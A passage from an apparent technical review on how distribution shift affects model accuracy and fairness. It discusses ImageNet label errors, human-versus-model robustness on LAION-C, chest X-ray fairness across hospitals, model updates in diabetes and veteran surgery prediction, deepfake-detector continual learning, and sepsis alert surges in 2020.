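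Some labels are wrong. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes by a large model on part of ImageNet and judged 44% of them to be correct, unclear or the fault of the label. But a person who knew the classes would find about 40% of the remaining mistakes obviously wrong, so bad labels don't explain all the mistakes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that 11.1% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, and that the share is far higher among images that every model misses. Of the ImageNetV2 images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 67% had a wrong label. Tests that collect only images on which models fail can therefore contain many wrong labels. In ImageNet-Hard, which is one of these tests, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label.

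These corrections can't be added together, because an unclear photograph may also have several valid labels. They also leave the comparison with people largely intact. Shankar and colleagues had already accepted several labels per image, and the models still lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues showed that ImageNetV2 is harder to label, which makes it more remarkable that trained people lost almost nothing. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that slightly harder images lowered the accuracy of 2020's models by several points but had very little effect on careful, trained people.

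### Tests that training data have caught up with

ImageNet-C, a test from 2019, adds noise, blur, simulated weather or compression artefacts to ImageNet photographs. These changes are out-of-distribution for a model trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is no longer true of models trained on images from across the web, where blurred and heavily compressed pictures are common. Such a model may score highly only because it was trained on the same kinds of distortion.

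Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a large web collection, and easily found images resembling those in ImageNet-C. They then designed six distortions that they expected to be rare on the web. The new test was farther from LAION than ImageNet-C was, at about 70 versus 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections. Models also scored much lower on the new test, but this is weaker evidence that its images were unfamiliar, because familiar images can also be hard to classify.

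When the researchers trained a model on 336,000 images with the new distortions, its accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on one distortion and from 25% to 67% on another. It is still unknown how much exposure to distorted images contributes to web-trained models' scores on ImageNet-C. To find out, someone would have to train a model on web images after removing the distorted ones.

Nineteen students then took the test in a darkened laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on the same task. The table gives average accuracy over five strengths of each distortion. The best model differs between rows and is chosen from the 18 for which they list detailed scores.

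| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small photographs | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitches (shifted strips and colours) | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Image redrawn in short vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard of lighter and darker squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers cut from other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
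| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9% overall, far below the average person. The reversal of the older pattern, in which people outscored models, therefore comes from newer models and not from an easier test. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person but below the best person.

The models outperform people most when something covers the object or the lighting changes. At full strength, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models then guess from the visible background, which is a form of shortcut learning. On mosaics and glitches, the best people still matched or slightly outperformed the models. People in this experiment had to answer quickly, whereas Shankar and colleagues' labellers took as long as they liked, so the two experiments compare the models with different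 human abilities.

### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now well behind the leading models, and researchers have tested newer ones on other kinds of changed images. Athreya and Malladi (*More Accurate, Less Human*, 2026) tested 45 models, including GPT-5 and Claude models, on identifying objects from 80 filled silhouettes. Thirty-four were more accurate than the ten people who had seen the same silhouettes.

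Some changes still cause large losses. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026, *VLM-RobustBench*) tested four families of open models that answer questions about images. A mild version of "glass blur", which scrambles fine detail as frosted glass does, lowered scores by about 8 points on average. Resampling and geometric distortions lowered them by up to 34 points. Changes that looked severe often lowered scores less than mild changes to the positions of pixels. Saxena and colleagues tested no people on these images, so the losses alone don't show that people do better.

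*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can name the distortion in an image, rather than the object. Three people, by majority vote, recognised over-smoothing 83% of the time, while models averaged 26%. The people recognised over-saturated colours only 25% of the time. Each of these human figures is based on about ten images, because the 256 images were spread over 27 distortions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave 18 models questions that most people can answer. The models did best on mathematics and algorithms, at 98%, and worst on questions about images, at 83%. People had the reverse order, scoring 76% on mathematics and algorithms and 84% on images, though on a somewhat different set of questions. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

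### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Two observers can have equal accuracy and fail on entirely different images. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

The observed agreement p_obs is the share of images that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance, given their accuracies. Suppose a person is right on 80% of images and a model on 90%. By chance, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of images. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.38. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

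*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that κ must approach zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. In the example, κ could be at most 0.62, and only if the person also missed every image the model missed. For a model with 98% accuracy, the maximum would be 0.15. A low κ is therefore poor evidence that a very accurate model sees differently from people.

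On LAION-C, κ between models and people was never much above 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by using different strategies from people. However, each image in their experiment had only one human response, so they could not calculate how well people agree with one another, the natural standard for comparison.

Athreya and Malladi found that 30 of the 34 models that beat people on silhouettes had a lower κ with people than people had with each other, with a median of 78% of the human value. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the human value. The estimates are imprecise because they come from only 80 images, but they suggest that a highly accurate model need not make unusual mistakes.

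Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used an older dataset with more kinds of distortion. A given setting of blur may be much harder for people than the same setting of contrast, so they ranked all 65 conditions by how much each lowered human accuracy. In 11 conditions, people did no better than chance, which makes agreement there almost meaningless. In the other conditions, people generally agreed with one another about which images were hard more than any model agreed with them. Models that combine vision and language came closest most consistently. Under mild distortion, several models also came close to matching people's choice of wrong answers.

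Training for robustness does not necessarily make models classify images more like people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Two adversarially trained classifiers labeled each image differently, one as a lion, for example, and the other as a race car. Sixty people chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of its images, while a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

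The classifiers' figures are less bad than they sound, because on every image one of the two classifiers had to match the person's choice and the other had to miss it, which fixed the average at 50%. Individual classifiers could still have scored differently, but none of the four matched people's choices more often than the others did. Seventeen other robust models, not used to create the images, give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

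Such differences also appear in ordinary scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared image descriptions by people with those from ten years of models. Recent models made fewer errors of every type but still sometimes relied on different parts of the image than people did.

### Distorted images and change over time

Li and colleagues built LAION-C with distortions that change the image but not the correct label, so it tests only covariate shift. A cat covered in stickers is still a cat, which is why human judgement can serve as the standard. It can't serve as the standard for concept shift, because people may be unaware of the change too. For example, a nurse who hasn't heard of a new home-visit programme would overestimate a patient's risk just as the model does. LAION-C also has the same number of images in every category, so it doesn't test label shift.

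Distortions are more useful for testing a technical change that a hospital can foresee. If a clinic plans to compress its skin photographs more heavily, it can compress the old ones and measure the loss in performance before the switch. However, a good score on a broad set of distortions does not predict how well a model will perform over time, because artificial robustness only weakly predicted natural robustness in Taori and colleagues' tests. Distortion tests also go out of date. LAION-C will stop testing models on unfamiliar distortions if those distortions enter training data, so Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it.

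ImageNetV2 is more relevant to time splits, although Recht and colleagues deliberately avoided a time difference. They used photographs from the original period because cars and mobile phones had since changed in appearance. Even so, the average model lost 11.8 points, about as much as the average loss across Wild-Time's six tasks, where years separated the training and test data. The tasks are too different to compare directly. But later data often come with new annotators and new rules about what to keep, so the drop measured on a time split can include the effect of those changes as well as the effect of time. Researchers could separate the two by collecting a second sample from the old period, as Recht and colleagues did. Shankar and colleagues left the question of how people would handle images from a later period to future work.

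The main image tests use classes of animals and objects, so they can't show whether a model performs worse for some groups of people. In LAION-C's training experiment, the model's errors on distorted images came largely from a lack of examples, since the pictures still contained enough information for it to learn from. Errors on images of an underrepresented group may have the same cause, but only a test on images of that group can show whether they do.

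## Experiments on whether fairness survives a new site or an update

Researchers can use chest X-rays to test whether fairness survives a new site or an update, because several hospitals have released large collections that record each patient's age and sex. They can train a model on one hospital's images and compare its fairness gaps there with its gaps on images from elsewhere. They can also compare a model's gaps before and after an update.

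### Fairness in Boston and elsewhere

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, used six public collections, which differ widely in how often doctors found nothing wrong and how often they found a collapsed lung:

| Collection | Place | Images | No finding | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 39.8% | 3.4% |
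| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 222,792 | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 53.8% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | not recorded | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 0.7% |

They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, one for every combination of four tasks, four patient attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The tasks were to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, and an image with no finding. The attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined.

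The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the rate of missed diagnoses. For a disease label, that is the false-negative rate. For the "no finding" label, it is the false-positive rate, because a false positive there labels a sick patient as healthy.

Ordinary training (ERM) produced gaps of up to 30 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. On the Boston images, other training methods could largely remove these gaps. For detecting an enlarged heart, ERM left a 20-point gap between these age groups, while Group DRO and a method called DANN closed it with a similar AUC. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the model's internal representation, and trains the model to make those predictions fail. However, among models for recognising images with no finding, those with smaller gaps in missed diagnoses had larger differences in calibration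 between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on the other five collections, merged into one. A model's AUC in Boston predicted its AUC elsewhere well for every task and attribute, but its fairness gap in Boston predicted its gap elsewhere much less reliably. Across the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the two gaps was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in three more. It reached 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, but was −0.50 for a collapsed lung with sex and race combined.

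A negative correlation means that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, so choosing the fairest model on Boston data would have been a poor strategy. It does not mean that gaps were wider on average outside Boston.

To see where a new gap comes from, the researchers split it into parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in group B's error rate) − (change in group A's error rate)

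One model was trained on the Stanford images to recognise images with no finding. At Stanford, its false-positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Testing at Stanford alone would not have shown that women would be affected more.

Only two of the six collections, Boston and Stanford, record race, so the evidence on whether racial fairness carries over from Boston comes from a single other site. The study also can't attribute the changes to one kind of shift, because both the inputs and the outcome rates differed significantly between collections. The results don't contradict the theorem that label shift within groups preserves equalized odds, because the theorem assumes a fixed threshold and Yang and colleagues chose a new one for each collection.

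### Models that encode less about the patient

Hospitals usually have to choose a model before anyone has tested it on their patients. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a measurement they could make in Boston that would predict a model's fairness at other sites. They froze each model's internal representation and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, sex or race from it. They used the classifier's performance to measure how much demographic information the model had encoded.

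Models that encoded more about patients' age or sex also had wider fairness gaps in Boston. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the task of recognising images with no finding, and 0.59 for sex in the task of recognising a collapsed lung.

The researchers next compared eight rules for choosing a model using only Boston data. They considered only models whose AUC was close to that of the best ERM model, and tested each rule on 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and demographic attribute. The benchmark was the model with the smallest fairness gap at the new site, which nobody could have identified in advance. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least information about the attribute came closer to this benchmark than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN, which deliberately removes demographic information, had the smallest average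 gap at the outside sites.

Shortcuts are a plausible explanation. Suppose most Boston patients with enlarged hearts are old. A model that can infer age from an X-ray may then raise its estimate for anyone who looks old and miss the disease in younger patients. A model that can't infer age can't use this shortcut. The harm depends on how age and disease are related at each hospital, so the gap changes when the model is used at a new one.

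The size of the benefit is less certain than the reported P value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. Comparing 42 results with 42 others could not produce a P value that small. It appears to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the results, and taking more resamples would lower it further with no change in the models' fairness.

A model can also encode an attribute without using it, and sometimes it should use it. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for example, and Yang and colleagues advise against removing all reliance on an attribute that helps cause a disease. They would match the model's reliance to the attribute's real causal effect, which is harder because someone has to know that effect first.

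### Equal test scores, different errors

Underspecification may be another reason why fairness fails to carry over. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers tend to treat these models as interchangeable, although they may behave quite differently outside that domain.

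One experiment compared ten models for recognising skin conditions. The researchers trained them identically, apart from the random seed, but the models' accuracy differed by skin type. Models for detecting eye disease from retinal photographs also diverged on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

Overall accuracy can hide differences between models' performance on a small group, so a developer could train several models and choose the one that does best in group B. But if the test set has few cases from group B, that model may have scored highest by chance. For example, ten models with a true accuracy of 80% will not all score 80% on 50 images.

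The same paper describes models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records, using hospital routines as well as the patients' condition. If a ward moved its blood tests from morning to evening, such a model's predictions could change even though the patients were no sicker. Two models with equal scores might depend on the routine to different degrees, and an ordinary test on data from the same period as the training data would not show which was more fragile.

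### Synthetic images for underrepresented groups

If a group has too few images, a developer can try to generate more. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models, which learn to produce new images resembling those in a collection. They could specify what an image should show, such as a woman with fluid in the lungs. They generated equal numbers of images for each group while keeping each disease as common as before, and trained a classifier on real and synthetic images together.

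They tested the method in three fields:

- For chest X-rays, they trained on about 201,000 images from Stanford and tested on the NIH collection. The average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2%, and the gap in AUC between women and men shrank by 44.6%.
- For tissue samples from breast cancer patients, accuracy at an unseen hospital rose by 48.5% over a model trained on unaltered real images.
- For skin conditions, they limited the training data to at most 100 images from the underrepresented sex. Sensitivity for three skin cancers rose by 27.3% on images from the original source and by 63.5% on images from Australia.

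All of these figures except the number of images are relative changes. For example, a 63.5% rise would increase a sensitivity of 40% to about 65%.

For tissue samples, most of the 48.5% gain could be achieved without a diffusion model. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and randomly altering the colours of real images prepares a model for that. The best model, which combined altered colours with synthetic images, was only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on altered colours alone. For skin conditions, however, combining standard alterations such as changes of colour and shape improved sensitivity but made the models less fair. Synthetic images improved sensitivity without reducing fairness.

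Ktena and colleagues' result for women and men also can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' finding that fairness often fails to carry over, because a model can rank patients equally well in both groups and still miss more diagnoses in one at a given threshold.

In the skin experiments, the diffusion model had also trained on unlabelled images from the sites used for testing. This is realistic for a clinic bringing a model to a new site, because it can photograph local patients before their diagnoses are available. Images from future years can't be collected in advance, so the gains in Australia may overstate how much the method would help a model that stays at one site for years.

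### A new site and a later year

Moving a model to another hospital and waiting five years both change the joint distribution P(x, y), but developers can test the model at another hospital now. For example, a model that relies on the hour of blood tests will probably do worse at a hospital with a different testing schedule, and its developer can discover this before the original hospital changes its schedule.

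Moving to a new site and the passage of time usually change the data in different ways, though. US census surveys allow a comparison because they cover every state over several years and support the same prediction tasks throughout, such as predicting income, employment or health insurance. In Chen, Raab and colleagues' census experiments, the outcome rate was mainly what changed over time, while the inputs differed more between states. If hospital data follow the same pattern, a test at another site overstates the covariate shift (change in the inputs) that a model will face over time and understates the change in how common the outcome is. These kinds of shift affect fairness measures differently, so a model could keep its demographic parity at one hospital for years and lose it as soon as it is moved to another.

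Moving a model to a new site also changes many things at once. The share of X-rays with no finding was 10% at Stanford and 40% in Boston, and few hospitals would see a change that large from one year to the next. The two collections also come from different scanners and patients. A large fairness gap at a new site may come from any of these differences or from several together.

Other changes happen only over time. A new treatment may reach every hospital in the same year, so no hospital has data yet on how patients will respond after it arrives. Testing at another site also misses feedback, because only patients at the hospital that uses the model have been treated on its advice. A fairness gap at a second site is a good reason to expect trouble later at the first, but the absence of a gap is weaker evidence that the model will remain fair.

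### Updating a diabetes model

Hospitals can update a model when conditions change, but the update may alter fairness. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) examined this in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, using data from glucose monitors worn by 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. A logistic regression model predicted whether someone would have a week with more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar, each lasting at least three hours.

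The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch. They compared four strategies: never updating the model, retraining it on the latest batch alone, retraining it on a random sample of all past data (about as large as one batch), and retraining it on all past data. The table gives the average gap in sensitivity between two groups, in percentage points.

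| Strategy | AUC | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Household income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their averages only partly support this. On average, retraining on the latest batch gave the widest gap for age but the narrowest for sex. Never updating the model gave the widest gaps for sex and education.

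The table is also weak evidence that the model became outdated. The model trained only on the first batch and never updated was about as accurate as one retrained on the latest batch. A model trained on a random sample of the same size did better than either, probably because the sample included weeks from more patients. Old data seem to have been as useful as new data here, so the main benefit of updating was a broader sample of people.

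Chance accounts for part of every gap in the table because the samples are small. Each dataset includes between 99 and 181 people, which leaves roughly 17 to 30 per batch, and each batch is then split into two groups. If both groups had a true sensitivity of 60% and 30 independent high-risk weeks each, their measured sensitivities would still differ by about 10 percentage points on average. Long-run records of US veterans allow a study of updating with many more patients.

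An update can change the prediction for a particular child even when the averages stay the same. To measure this, the researchers retrained each model on random resamples of its training data and checked how often the copies agreed. They disagreed least when they had all past data. Between one update and the next, up to 7% of predictions flipped from low risk to high risk or back. More than a fifth of a child's predictions flipped across updates for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The figures were 4.2% for older children and 1.3% for younger ones. Each difference amounts to a handful of children in a sample of this size, but neither AUC nor a fairness gap would show that a family's alert had appeared after one update and disappeared after another.

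The researchers also tried to avoid unreliable predictions by having the model make none for patients unlike those in its training data. This generally improved overall performance on the remaining cases, but 8.4% of children from lower-income households lost more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income households.

### Deepfake detectors and forgotten groups

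Keeping all past data worked well in the diabetes study, but storage costs and privacy rules can prevent it. The alternative is continual learning, in which a model trains on each new batch of data using a method that limits how much it forgets. Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, studied how continual learning affects fairness in deepfake detectors, which distinguish real photographs of faces from fabricated ones. These detectors need frequent updates because new image generators appear constantly.

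The researchers trained a detector on datasets from 11 generators, one after another in order of release. They tested six continual-learning methods. EWC, which Yao and colleagues also tested, protects parameters that mattered for earlier datasets. DER++ and GradMatch retrain the detector on a small store of old images. SOYO, S-Prompts and PINA learn a separate set of extra inputs, called prompts, for each dataset and match every test image to one of these sets. For comparison, they also trained one detector on all data accumulated so far and another on each new dataset with no protection against forgetting.

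Training on the accumulated data kept average accuracy near 99%. SOYO ended at about 93%, and DER++ and GradMatch ended at about 88%. Without protection, accuracy fell to 46.6% by the fifth dataset.

The next table shows fairness on test images from the first generator, before any update and after all 11 datasets. A score of 0 means groups are equal, and 1 is the greatest possible disparity.

| Training | Gender, equalized odds | Skin tone, equalized odds | Skin tone, accuracy | Age, accuracy |
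|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.004 | 0.119 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| All data accumulated | 0.002 | 0.115 | 0.062 | 0.020 |
| No protection | 0.172 | 0.445 | 0.414 | 0.104 |
| EWC | 0.154 | 0.388 | 0.457 | 0.109 |
| DER++ | 0.050 | 0.281 | 0.288 | 0.215 |
| GradMatch | 0.081 | 0.249 | 0.231 | 0.221 |
| SOYO | 0.011 | 0.231 | 0.547 | 0.137 |
| S-Prompts | 0.024 | 0.213 | 0.286 | 0.166 |
| PINA | 0.023 | 0.241 | 0.531 | 0.110 |

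Every continual-learning method widened all four disparities, while training on all the data kept them near or below their starting values. High accuracy did not prevent these disparities. SOYO, for example, forgot less overall than DER++ or GradMatch, but its accuracy differed more between skin tones than that of the detector with no protection against forgetting. All six methods also had a larger accuracy gap between age groups than the unprotected detector.

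Earlier studies had concluded that continual learning can improve fairness. Das and colleagues object that those studies relied on a single fairness measure or introduced demographic groups one after another, which rarely happens in practice. Their own results show why one measure is not enough. On test images from some of the later generators, DER++ came to label faces as fake at more similar rates across age groups, which improved demographic parity, but its accuracy across those groups became less equal.

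The table shows how well a detector still identifies the oldest fakes, which matters because people can keep using old generators. This kind of forgetting should do less harm in a readmission model, which is less likely to encounter patients like those of ten years ago unless old conditions return.

Das and colleagues also tested whether the groups that suffered most were those with the fewest images. Group size partly explained the results for GradMatch, because each group's share of the stored images followed its share of the training data, so small groups got less rehearsal. The accuracy of SOYO, a prompt-based method, in matching images to the right dataset did not follow group size. It correctly matched fewer than half of the images of people with the darkest skin tones, compared with 50% to 60% for the lightest tones, although the training data included more dark-skinned faces than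 light-skinned ones. Children were as scarce as older people, but SOYO matched them as well as it matched adults. EWC protected the features it needed for dark-skinned women, who made up about 12% of the data, better than those it needed for women with medium skin tones, who made up about 34%. Balancing the stored images would therefore address one cause of unequal forgetting, but a team would still have to measure accuracy in each group after every update.

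## Long-run records of prediction tools in medicine and criminal justice

Bilionis and colleagues' diabetes study had fewer than 200 young people in each dataset, too few to reliably separate changes in fairness from chance. Davis and colleagues used a far larger set of records, covering 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, to follow three prediction models for almost ten years.

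### Ten years of surgery on US veterans

Davis and colleagues trained random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They measured each model's performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The inputs, which did not include race or ethnicity, followed a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons that surgeons use to discuss risks with patients before an operation.

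Davis and colleagues built these models from old records, and no one used them to guide care. The study therefore shows how such models would have performed, not what happened to patients whose surgeons relied on one. This is partly an advantage for measuring drift, because a prediction that no surgeon sees can't change the outcome.

The mix of patients changed over the decade. Women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023. Recorded kidney failure rose from 11.5% of cases in 2013 to 14.6% in later years, yet the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. This suggests concept shift, although hospitals may simply have recorded more diagnoses.

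The table shows how the models did on 2013 records that Davis and colleagues had kept out of training. Gaps are in percentage points.

| | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.877 | 0.760 | 0.851 |
| Threshold for a high-risk flag | 3.8% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Sensitivity | 81.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 67.8% | 81.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 3.7% | 18.1% | 8.2% |
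| Accuracy | 77.6% | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy gap, women minus men | +12.5 | +9.6 | +9.0 |
| Sensitivity gap, women minus men | +8.6 | −13.8 | −17.9 |
| Accuracy gap, Black minus White | +2.0 | −0.5 | +1.3 |

Accuracy means something rather narrow when an outcome is rare. If q is the outcome rate,

accuracy = q · sensitivity + (1 − q) · specificity

For pneumonia, the outcome rate q is 2.3%, so accuracy is 0.023 × 72.2% (sensitivity) + 0.977 × 81.0% (specificity) = 80.8%, almost the same as specificity. A model that flagged nobody would be 97.7% accurate. When accuracy falls in this study, it is mostly because the model flags more patients who will not have the outcome.

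Women's lower rates of all three outcomes also explain how the models could be much more accurate for them and still miss a larger share of their readmissions and pneumonias. When the same threshold applies to everyone, a smaller share of women is likely to cross it, which raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. Women were the underrepresented group, and the models performed better or worse for them depending on the measure.

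### Gaps that widened and gaps that narrowed

Accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three models, most of all for readmission. The effect on fairness varied by outcome, group and measure.

For pneumonia, accuracy fell for both Black and White patients but fell faster for Black patients, and the gap grew. The model had been slightly more accurate for Black patients in 2013, so the faster decline must have erased that lead first. Specificity followed the same pattern, so the extra errors were mostly false alarms, and the result doesn't imply that the model missed more pneumonia cases among Black patients. The readmission model had the largest overall decline, but its racial gaps stayed stable.

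The accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes. The models were already more accurate for women, so the wider gap means that men's accuracy fell further than women's. The larger loss was therefore in the majority group, which had 91% of the operations, although theory suggests that a small group is at greater risk when conditions change.

Davis and colleagues also measured calibration with the integrated calibration index, the average distance between predicted risks and observed frequencies, where zero is perfect. In the pneumonia model, the calibration gap between the sexes narrowed because calibration deteriorated for men and stayed stable for women. The gap also narrowed in the mortality model. A hospital that tracked only the calibration gap would have concluded that its pneumonia model was becoming fairer, even though the accuracy gap widened among the same patients.

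By race, calibration gaps were generally stable, except for an increase in 2023 in the pneumonia and readmission models.

### Updates aimed at the whole population

Davis and colleagues also maintained an updated copy of each model. A drift detector monitored calibration across all patients together. When calibration worsened, a testing procedure selected the mildest correction that would improve the predictions. The mortality model had two corrections in ten years, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Four of the twelve corrections came in 2014, the first year after training, and another four in 2020.

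Updating stabilised overall calibration in the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy. In the readmission model it restored both. Its effects on fairness were mixed:

| Model, measure and groups | Gap without updating | Gap with updating |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy, Black and White | Widened | Still widened, though both groups improved |
| Readmission, accuracy, Black and White | Stable | Stable |
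| Readmission, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to about its initial size |
| Death, accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, accuracy, women and men | Widened | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia, calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, and wider than without updating in later years |

Davis and colleagues found no sign in their test that updating eased the widening accuracy gap between women and men in the pneumonia model (P values of 0.73 to 0.75), though they credit it with doing so in their discussion.

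The type of update helps explain the mixed results. Every correction that the procedure could choose was a form of recalibration, which replaces a predicted risk p with a corrected risk r(p). None retrained the model. If the correction keeps patients in the same order, then

r(p) ≥ t exactly when p ≥ r⁻¹(t)

where t is the threshold. For a hospital that keeps its threshold fixed, recalibration therefore has the same effect on flags as moving the threshold for everyone. Suppose the pneumonia model's predictions have become twice as high as they should be, and recalibration halves them. Patients whose original prediction was between 3.7% and 7.4% lose their flags. If 10% of the men who stay free of pneumonia are in that range and only 4% of the women, specificity rises by 10 points for men and 4 points for women, and the gap shrinks by 6 points. If the two shares are equal, the gap doesn't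 move.

Recalibrating all patients together gives any two patients with the same original prediction the same corrected one. If Black and White patients with a predicted risk of 5% now have different true risks, this update can't account for that difference. Recalibrating each group separately or retraining the model with new inputs might, but Davis and colleagues tested neither.

Fewer flags also mean more missed cases. The readmission model's sensitivity had risen over the years as its accuracy fell, which is consistent with the model overestimating risk. Updating the model restored its accuracy but lowered its sensitivity below the 2013 level. Whether the update was an improvement overall depends on how harmful a missed readmission is compared with an unnecessary flag.

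Davis and colleagues call their work exploratory. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, though they used a stricter significance threshold (0.01) than the usual 0.05. Accuracy and specificity are nearly equal in these models, so trends in both count as one finding. The tests were also for straight-line trends, so they could miss a gap that opened in 2020 and closed again. The study is strong evidence that fairness gaps can move in either direction over a decade and that updating models for the whole population doesn't reliably control them. It is weaker evidence about which groups will be worse off, since more than 90% of the operations were on men and all were in one health system.

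### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic

Hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when the coronavirus arrived. The model, built by the records company Epic, alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan turned the alerts off because nurses reported that there were too many.

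Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day. They lined up the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case:

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
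| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after, alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. Part of the rise in the alert rate can be explained without any change in the kind of patient who sets off an alert, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and healthier patients stayed away. If hospitals had lost only patients without alerts, the earlier 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of the remaining patients. The rest of the increase, from 14% to 21%, requires new alerts.

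Davis and colleagues cite this episode as drift that disrupted the model's performance. Wong and colleagues are more careful, because they did not measure accuracy. Many of the new patients were gravely ill, and the alerts may have been right about that. But Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had planned their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could set off the wrong treatment. Hospitals can see from alert counts within days that a model's workload has changed, long before anyone can check the outcomes, but they can't tell from the counts alone whether sicker patients have arrived or the model has begun to misjudge them.

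The count also has no breakdown by race, sex or age. *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model* (Byrd et al., 2023) does report results by group for another commercial model, which predicts whether a patient's condition will worsen. The model's measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. An audit that drops patients with missing demographic data would leave out the second group.

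### An early-warning system in Toronto

The record is more complete for CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced in October 2020. It monitors patients on general medical wards and alerts staff to those at high risk of dying or needing intensive care. The hospital also set a procedure for responding to alerts, in which staff promptly reassess the patient and review the plan of care.

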